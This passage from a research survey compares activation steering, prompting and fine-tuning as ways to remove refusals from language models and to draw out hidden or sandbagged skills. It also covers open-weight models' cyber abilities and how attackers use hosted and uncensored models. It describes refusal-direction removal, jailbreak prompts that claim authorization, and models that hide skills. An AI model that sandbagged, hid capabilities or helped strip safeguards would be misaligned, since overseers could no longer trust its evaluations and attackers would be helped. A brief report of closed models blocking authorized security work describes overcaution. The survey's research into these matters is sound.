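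In the two-number model of refusal, removing the refusal component moved a harmful request from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), where its reading was 0. Suppose that a jailbreak version of the request produces (1.2, −0.5) instead. Its reading is 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is below the threshold of 1, so the model answers and the attacker succeeds without reaching the steered state. The adversarial suffix that Arditi's group studied suppressed the refusal direction and seems to have worked in roughly this way.

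Under the theorems, a prompt fails to match a steered activation even if its own activation differs by only a billionth. The experiments add to this by showing that the prompts tested produced activations far from the steered ones. That makes it more plausible, but doesn't establish, that steered models behave in ways that prompted ones do not. The researchers tried a tiny share of all possible prompts, mostly on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and they leave open whether some prompt could come close.

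In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that steering and a good prompt pushed a Llama model and a Qwen model toward the same answers through very different activations. They used harmless tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish, and compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts whose examples they had scrambled. Their steering vectors were 26 times as large as the median difference between the two prompts' activations in Llama, and 77 times as large in Qwen. At that size, steering produced 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one in Llama, and 54% in Qwen. When they shrank the vectors to the size of the median difference, the effect fell below 2%. They studied one task per model and picked tasks where steering worked well, so the ratios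 may not be typical.

A state that prompting can't reach could also be less useful to an attacker. Mishra and colleagues describe steering as a stronger channel of control than prompting, but note that stronger persona steering turned the output of two of their three models into garbage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this kind of damage. It assumes that activations normally stay near a curved surface, or manifold, and that the rest of the network becomes less reliable as steering pushes them away from it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives some evidence from simple tasks, such as working out which day comes four days after Monday. Ordinary steering, which moves activations in a straight line, took them far from the manifold, while steering along the manifold gave outputs closer to the model's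 natural ones.

### Examples and steering as shifts in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set aside whether the internal states match and modeled behavior instead. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing a psychopath". Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering changes how likely the model considered it before seeing any evidence. Their formula is

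log(odds) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's starting position. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's behavior. Because α is above zero, each further example counts for less than the one before.

Suppose, using invented values, that b = −4, a = 2, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples to reach even odds of adopting the persona, since 0.5 × √64 = 4. Steering with m = 1 contributes 2, so the model needs only 16 examples. At 16 examples, this steering raises the rate at which the model adopts the persona from about 12% to 50%.

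Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain statements. The questions covered five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. When a prompt contained many examples, that behavior was already close to its maximum at every steering strength. If refusal worked the same way, steering's advantage over prompting would shrink toward zero as an attacker added examples.

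Bigelow and colleagues' formula may well not apply to harmful tasks. Giving competent help with one is far harder than answering yes to a statement about one's personality, and the formula was fitted to averages over many questions. It also breaks down when steering is very strong, and in at least one other model steering had no clear effect. Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but object that examples in a prompt and steering are not equivalent inside the model. Both can be right, because the formula predicts how often a model gives an answer, and that doesn't require prompting and steering to produce the same activations.

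*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points out that any prompt can be written as a form of steering, where the vectors added are the differences between the model's activations on the same reply with and without the added instruction. It found that prompts change some tokens' activations strongly and barely change others, whereas common steering methods add the same vector to every token. Steering that varied its strength by token, as prompts do, worked better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation has exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. This result holds within a single layer with everything else fixed, and the paper does not claim that it extends to a whole model.

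These results go from prompts to steering, but an attacker without white-box access needs text that does what steering does. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, found that text could reproduce the behavior of a steering vector almost perfectly when the goal was to make a model answer in German, but only partly when it was to stop the model refusing. In the refusal tests, the text did well at avoiding refusal phrases but less well when a classifier checked for harmful content.

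Some behaviors may be impossible to produce with any prompt. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence that a trained model uses to update its predictions, and conclude that prompting has fundamental limits that only changing the weights can overcome. A limit on behavior is more relevant to misuse than a limit on internal states, but their supporting experiments were small educational ones that did not test refusal.

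### What steering shows about a hosted model

Mishra and colleagues conclude that breaking a model's safeguards with steering does not by itself show that users of a hosted version could break them with prompts. To illustrate this, they compare steering with one very simple attack that changes only the text, using 572 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies without a refusal phrase.

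| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

The last model had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed. The text attack never worked on it, and steering worked 91% of the time. Reporting only the steering result would overstate what the text attack could do to a hosted copy, while reporting only the text result would understate the danger of releasing the weights. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks report the two separately. The 91-point gap does not measure comparative uplift, though, because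 a better prompt might have succeeded.

On the other five of the seven models, the simple text attack came within 7 points of steering or slightly beat it, even though the theorems imply that it almost surely never reproduced a steered state. A proof that no prompt can reach a state therefore doesn't show that a hosted model is safe. When steering succeeds on a model, that is still a reason to test the model more thoroughly with prompts, particularly since success rates for tampering and prompt attacks tend to be correlated across models.

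## Two tests in which prompting did better than steering

Besides stopping a model from refusing, an attacker might want it to use a hidden skill, one that ordinary requests don't bring out, or to include particular content in its answers. Researchers have compared prompting with steering for both purposes, mostly on harmless tasks, and prompting usually did better. For hidden skills, though, the result depends heavily on the kind of steering.

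### Models with a hidden skill

It is hard to test a method for drawing out a model's skill, because nobody knows how well the model can actually do. If a new prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the model might be unable to answer the remaining questions, or a better method might have gotten it to answer them.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding the skills themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows what such a password-locked model can do, and researchers can then see how close they get without it:

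recovery = (A − A_locked) / (A_password − A_locked)

A is the model's accuracy with the method, A_locked is its accuracy with neither the method nor the password, and A_password is its accuracy with the password. In an invented example, a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password. A method that raises its score to 70% recovers 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%.

The test measures access to a skill that the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the skill.

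They used the models to test fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each had its own password. When there were no demonstrations but answers could be checked, reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) also often worked. It did worse on math, because the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

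Greenblatt and colleagues did not test steering. They warn that their models are poorly suited to judging prompts, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist jailbreaks. A prompt may therefore open one of these locks only because the lock was weak.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and edits on locked models

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models. It also introduced a harder lock that adds circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the model's internal activations. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could draw out hidden skills and steering could not, though only fine-tuning worked for code generation.

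In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison on the base and instruction-tuned Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Two of the methods change only text, either by putting five worked examples in the prompt or by writing the opening words of the model's reply. "Trained head adjustments" are small learned changes to the outputs of selected attention heads, with the original weights unchanged.

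| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Harder lock, base | Harder lock, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Opening words supplied | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained head adjustments | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the ordinary lock, prompting with five examples beat LoRA by 19 points on one model and 30 on the other. Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the study by Greenblatt and colleagues, possibly because it had too few demonstrations. In that study, fine-tuning needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues wanted to see what a small number could do. The LoRA scores also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of about 12 points on the base model.

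Results on the harder lock were mixed. On the base model, supplying the opening words did slightly better than any form of tampering. On the instruction-tuned model, the trained head adjustments beat the better prompt by 11 points, a positive comparative uplift, at least against the two prompting methods tried. None of these methods added a steering vector, so the table is not direct evidence for or against the claim that steering fails.

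Niyigaba and colleagues also combined prompting with an edit that switches off selected attention heads. The edit added at most 1.4 points on the locked models, but far more on models that were underperforming only because of an instruction in their prompt. With five examples in the prompt, it raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 20.0% to 47.1%. The edit is useful to a tester who suspects that a model is holding back, but an attacker who controls the prompt could delete the instruction instead.

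As in *The Elicitation Game*, prompting did better than steering in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). That paper examined Llama 3.3 70B while it underperformed on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. One kind of steering had almost no effect, and another recovered part of the lost performance but may only have added noise. Adding a simple suffix to the prompt worked best. The paper cautions that a more capable model with a real motive to hide a skill might recognize such a suffix and ignore it.

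### Steering that opened the locks

Le and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at steering failed because they used the wrong operation. Rather than adding a fixed vector, they set the model's reading along a direction to the value it has when the model answers properly:

x′ = x − (r · x) r + t r

Here r is the direction that separates locked from unlocked activations, and t is the target reading. Setting t = 0 gives the formula for removing a refusal component. Marshall and colleagues had already objected that a reading of zero is not necessarily neutral, and the locked models show that this can make a large difference.

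In one small Qwen model, the reading was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Le and colleagues moved the reading gradually from one value to the other. Accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, a reading of roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Removal brings the reading only to 0, 29% of the way, which is not enough to unlock the model. Averaged over four runs on this model, removal recovered 34% of the hidden performance and using the target reading recovered 98%.

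Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, setting the reading recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance, about as much as fine-tuning. Removal recovered between 6% and 101%. On the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, the new method recovered 94% and 99% for the two Mistral versions and 44% for Gemma 2 9B. It also worked for code generation on three models specialized in programming, but recovered only 39% on a general model.

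So the claim that steering can't unlock a password-locked model is too strong, at least for multiple-choice questions. But this doesn't show that someone without the password could do the same. Le and colleagues calculated both r and t from activations recorded while the model was answering properly, which usually meant using the password. When they didn't use the password at all, recovery on WMDP questions was only about 28%. Their main comparison was with fine-tuning and other edits, so it doesn't show whether the method would beat a good prompt.

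Choosing the right answer letter is a weak test of whether a model can explain or carry out a task. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, which was harder to unlock, steering seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues looked only at which letter the model favored. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

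### Making a model express a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with many kinds of steering on a different task, in which a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while incorporating an unrelated concept. The concept might be a topic, such as apple trees, or a rule, such as including a telephone number. None of the hundreds of concepts requires the model to overcome a refusal.

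A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it expresses the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. This penalizes a lopsided reply much more than an ordinary average would. Suppose a user asks for help fixing a program, and the model writes a fluent paragraph about apple trees instead. The ratings are 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. A reply whose only flaw is some clumsy phrasing might get 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5.

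| Method | How it works | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in the text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trained changes to the activations of prompt tokens, which depend on the activation | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | A trained steering direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a feature found by a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts | 0.165 |

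Prompting scored highest, but it got less than half of the maximum score. Difference in means got about a quarter of prompting's score. Arditi and colleagues used the same calculation to find the refusal direction, so a method that works very well against refusal can be poor at making a model talk about apple trees. Stronger steering does not solve the problem, because Wu and colleagues found that it made models follow their instructions less well.

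*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's concepts come from features found by sparse autoencoders, so they are often very narrow, and that its instructions are a general sample not designed to test particular concepts. Part of the usual procedure may favor steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, picks the steering strength that scores best for each concept, whereas a prompt has no such setting to adjust.

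### Later attempts to close the gap

Part of the poor result for sparse autoencoders came from using the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, but not both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score on Gemma 2 9B and brought it level with, or close to, the best steering methods of that type. Even tripling the score of 0.165 gives only about 0.5, which is well below the score for prompting.

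Better training helped more. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering to make replies containing the concept more likely than replies without it, and to do the reverse when the aim was to suppress the concept. They report that this "substantially narrows the gap with prompting" on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

The strongest claim for steering comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, whose method varies the strength of steering from token to token. This method compared favorably with prompting on AxBench and at producing personas. It prompts the model for a concept, then trains the steering to imitate the prompt's effect on the activations in cases where the prompt worked. Steering may be able to outperform the prompt because it doesn't learn from the prompt's failures.

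This result is less useful to an attacker than it first appears, because the method needs a prompt that already produces the behavior at least some of the time. It could make the behavior more reliable, but it would not help much with behavior that no known prompt can produce.

Steering scores also depend on the minimum quality that researchers require. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored AxBench results with minimum ratings for fluency and following instructions. As the minimum rose from 1.0 to 1.5, a gap between steering methods shrank from 186 to 46 percentage points, measured as improvement over the unsteered model. The methods with the strongest effects lost the most. At 1.7, no concept met the requirement for every method.

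### Why steering can stop refusals but struggle to supply a skill

A fixed steering vector is the same for every question. Suppose a test has four options per question and each letter is correct equally often. If a vector pushes the model toward "B", the model will be right a quarter of the time, and pushing it toward another letter is no better. To do well, the model has to work out each answer itself, and the vector can only help it use what is already in its weights.

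Removing refusal needs nothing more than that. Once the model has started to answer, its own knowledge does the rest.

The password-locked models provide fairly direct evidence for this explanation. Le and colleagues took a direction and a target reading from grade-school science questions, then applied them to questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. This recovered about 90% of the hidden performance with only a handful of recorded examples. The science questions can't have supplied the missing knowledge, so the direction must have controlled whether the model held back. The direction was also specific to how the skill had been hidden. One taken from models that had been instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing in models that had been locked by fine-tuning.

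The AxBench result needs a somewhat different explanation, because the models already know about apple trees. The task is probably hard because of timing. A good reply brings in the concept where it fits and otherwise follows the instruction, but a constant vector pushes equally hard at every token. A vector strong enough to guarantee a mention can easily pull the rest of the reply away from the instruction. This explanation fits the uneven effect of prompts that Heyman and Vandeputte found, and it fits the AxBench ranking. LoReFT, whose changes depend on the activation, did better there than the fixed directions, although differences in training could explain some of that.

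A prompt can also contain information that the model lacks, as the French–English dictionary does, and the model can look up a different part of it for each word. A fixed vector can't practically do this. If a model lacks the knowledge needed for a harmful task, removing its refusals doesn't supply that knowledge. The attacker would have to obtain it first, then put it into the prompt or train it into the weights.

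## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared on security tasks

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same kind of help, so a model that refuses attackers may refuse defenders too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents hacked into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When investigators tried to use closed models such as Claude Opus for reverse engineering, the models' safeguards blocked them because the work looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

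A defender could state in the prompt that the security work is authorized, steer an open model away from refusing, or fine-tune it. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) compared all three on the same 60 prompts. Steering made the models much more willing to answer misuse requests but hardly improved their security work. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the security score, although some of that gain may come from how the answers were scored.

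### Sixty prompts and eleven conditions

Half of the prompts are authorized defensive tasks, such as classifying a vulnerability from an advisory, finding the security-relevant change in a patch, or repairing unsafe code. Another 20 are ordinary tasks in arithmetic, logic and formatting. The last 10 are probes, which are requests for high-level help with unauthorized activity but not for working attack instructions.

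Each security task lists concepts that a good answer should contain, and the security score is the fraction that appear in the answer. The general score is calculated the same way for ordinary tasks. A phrase search identifies refusals. Unsafe compliance is the share of probes on which the model does not refuse and writes something that reads like a procedure.

The main comparison used three Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Across the three models, each condition produced 90 replies to security tasks and 30 to probes. The prompting condition told the model that the work was authorized. The steering conditions removed either one refusal direction or a set of four. The three controls were a random direction, a direction associated with harmless requests, and a refusal direction computed from prompts on matched topics. Isaac and Gervais fine-tuned with LoRA on 240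 generated security examples, 480 ordinary ones, or both.

The uplift column below is each method's security score minus the 0.47 that the authorization prompt achieved.

| Method | Security score | Uplift over prompt | Security refusals | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Authorization prompt | 0.47 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
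| Remove refusal direction | 0.50 | +0.03 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Remove four refusal directions | 0.51 | +0.04 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove topic-matched direction | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Remove harmless direction | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Remove random direction | 0.47 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| LoRA, security tasks | 0.87 | +0.40 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| LoRA, refusal suppression | 0.87 | +0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
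| LoRA, refusal suppression and ordinary tasks | 0.84 | +0.37 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| LoRA, ordinary tasks only | 0.50 | +0.03 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

### Why removing refusals hardly raised the score

The unmodified models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so removing refusals could add little to their overall score of 0.46. If refusals scored zero, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted (0.46 / 0.83). Ending every refusal without changing anything else would therefore have raised the overall score to roughly 0.55.

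Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of security tasks to 11%, but removing a random direction and using the authorization prompt each reduced them to the same level. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the refusal direction had any special effect on these tasks. Isaac and Gervais also intervened at a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the model, so their method was probably a weaker form of refusal removal.

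Removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance on the probes from 3 replies in 30 to 14, while removing a random direction left it at 3. A security company would regard this increase as a harmful side effect, but an attacker would make the edit to get it. The authorization prompt got 2 unsafe replies, 12 fewer than steering. This is a large increase in compliance, at least over one simple prompt, but nobody knows whether any of the 14 replies would have helped an attacker, because the probes were deliberately non-operational and the scoring looked only for procedural wording.

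The gain of 0.03 on security tasks also looks unreliable. When Isaac and Gervais repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with some randomness in its replies, using three seeds, removing the direction raised the security score only from 0.46 to 0.47, while unsafe compliance rose from 0 to 0.53. In a pilot on 26 of the prompts, removing the direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 8 to 12 points out of 100 and slightly raised the score of only a still smaller model. Removing the direction more strongly never brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model's security score back to its unmodified level, even though at one strength the model complied unsafely with all six of the pilot's probes.

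Removing four refusal directions left unsafe compliance at 0.10. This is odd because Piras and colleagues, cited by Young, reported that removing several directions worked better than removing one. Isaac and Gervais conclude that the choice and number of directions should be treated as separate variables. The four directions may also have been a poor match for refusal in these models.

### What the LoRA score measures

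LoRA trained on security tasks beat the authorization prompt by 0.40. Ending refusals can explain only about 0.09 of the LoRA's improvement over the unmodified model, so most of the improvement must have come from different answers to tasks the model was already attempting.

Those answers may have been more competent, or they may have matched the scoring better. A model trained on 240 security answers can learn what such answers usually mention, and mentioning those things raises the score. Isaac and Gervais kept the test prompts out of the training data, but both sets were about defensive security. A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean the model solved 87% of the tasks.

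Running the code is a better check, and this was done for four repair tasks on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model passed one task unmodified, one with the authorization prompt, and one with the single refusal direction removed. The two LoRA versions each passed two, but so did the model under the better kind of steering, with four directions removed. A difference of one task is too small to support any ranking.

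The comparison also gave LoRA more information, since LoRA trained on 240 examples and the prompt only stated that the work was authorized. In the earlier tests on password-locked Mistral models, five worked examples in the prompt beat LoRA on the ordinary lock. Adding a few of the security examples to the prompt might have closed much of the gap here too. Isaac and Gervais also left stronger jailbreak prompts out of the comparison, so the 0.40 is uplift over one simple prompt, and the uplift over the best prompt could be much smaller.

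Two of the other LoRA results are useful for judging fine-tuning services. The version trained for "refusal suppression" performed almost exactly like the one trained on security tasks. Each used 240 security examples, and the paper lists only one set of that size, so the two may have had the same training data. The version trained only on ordinary tasks, with no security content, raised unsafe compliance from 3 to 9 replies out of 30. Isaac and Gervais cite earlier work that found fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. The effect varied by model, and the largest model showed no unsafe compliance under any form of LoRA.

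### From short answers to long attacks

Each of these tasks calls for only a single reply, and the models tested are far smaller than an attacker would choose for serious hacking. Larger and newer models may respond differently to steering, particularly since Young found that resistance to refusal removal varied by model pair and method. Many attacks also require an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, and small effects can accumulate over a long task.

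Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any error ends the attempt. The attack then succeeds 52% of the time (0.98³²). An edit that lowered reliability to 95% per step would cut this to 19%, a loss that a test of single replies might not detect. But if the original model also refused 1% of steps and each refusal ended the attempt, refusals would prevent more than a quarter of otherwise successful attacks. Real agents can retry, which weakens both effects, so the results on short tasks don't show whether steering would help or hurt a long attack.

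Recent tests of large open-weight models suggest that refusals may be a minor obstacle, and removing them adds little when a model already attempts nearly everything. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely interfered with its evaluations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task but complied after a few repeated attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

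These models failed for reasons other than refusals. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 tended to stall at about step 11. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, similarly reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of multi-step challenges but solved none of them. Kimi K3 was considerably more reliable but had no verified solutions on a harder set of challenges. Removing refusals would not fix either weakness, though further training might.

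### An edited open model or a prompted hosted one

Steering requires the weights, so an attacker who chooses it gives up the strongest models, which are available only as hosted services. The comparison between the two options is

uplift across models = S(open model, tampered) − S(hosted model, best prompting)

where S is again the share of tasks that the attacker completes. An edit could improve an open model a great deal and still leave this number negative.

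AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, its internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released 5 months earlier.

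Open models lagged further behind closed ones in the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. On long attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore probably more than 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also did little to draw out the open models' full ability, and thinks its results slightly underestimate that ability. A skilled attacker who fine-tuned an open model for hacking might narrow the gap.

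Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice, while the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

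These figures overstate what an attacker could get by prompting a hosted model, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. The US scores are therefore closer to a ceiling for the second term of the formula. The actual value depends on how many blocked requests an attacker can get through with better prompts. The evaluation did not measure this, so we don't know whether the uplift across models is positive or negative. The simulated network also had no active defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company.

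The open models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with tasks that the model sometimes completes, but not with a step that it can never get past.

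### What attackers have been seen using

Some of the most direct evidence comes from prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' own computers, which were running AI coding tools and similar applications (Biasini, 2026, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*). The attackers usually just claimed to have permission, much as the authorization prompt did in the test on Qwen models, and the model complied. Most did not use sophisticated jailbreaks. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Another met resistance only after a model had helped build the tools for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic.

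Skill made a large difference. The novices built working programs with limited functions but struggled to improve them, while experts got sophisticated results from the same kinds of service. An uncensored model would not have given the novices that expertise.

Google's security analysts also mostly observed attackers using hosted models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed groups that used Gemini for research, phishing and coding, sometimes while posing as security researchers. One group based in China used Gemini several days a week, but the model did not comply when the group prompted it to help create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

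The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that state-backed and criminal groups were still using commercial models, and that some were pooling accounts and automatically registering new ones to avoid bans and payment. It also describes attackers experimenting with giving a model a collection drawn from more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which supplies specialist knowledge through text without changing the weights.

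The same edition reports the first case in which Google believes that criminals used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The analysts were highly confident because of the style of the code, which included long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They did not think the model was Gemini, but they did not identify it. The case is evidence that AI helped, but not that anyone had jailbroken or edited the model.

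Advertisements are weaker evidence than logs because a seller's claim that a model is uncensored does not establish what the customer is using. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service on a hacking forum that could generate malware and was offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Another service was advertised as a custom AI that ran on its own servers, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which suggests demand for hosted models among criminals.

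Criminals could be using edited models widely even if, as Google's analysts say, they struggle to develop custom ones, because downloading a model that someone else has edited is much easier than building one. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Newsmax, describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of open models running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. The companies found hundreds of instances with guardrails explicitly removed. They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. One of the researchers called some of the use "obviously criminal", but the report does not document particular crimes.

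Investigators are also more likely to see misuse of hosted models. Google can examine activity on Gemini, and the logs Talos collected come from applications that mostly connect to cloud services. Anthropic was able to ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reports, because it runs the service. Someone who uses an edited model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider, so the small number of documented cases doesn't mean few people do it.

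## How useful the answers are after a jailbreak and after an edit

A jailbreak prompt or weight edit that stops a model from refusing a task can also make the model worse at that task. Most of the evidence on the size of this drop comes from harmless tasks, because researchers can check those answers.

### Answers that comply but do not help

Researchers reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and they printed the start of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing a bomb-maker could use.

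They then built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, from 313 requests that the major developers all prohibit and whose answers a person with internet access could check. A language model judges whether each reply refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings for how specific and how convincing a reply is run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.5. An empty reply scores 0, the same as a refusal.

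Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, a search for refusal phrases overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average on the scale from 0 to 1, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also ranked the jailbreaks poorly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it ranked higher tended to be less useful.

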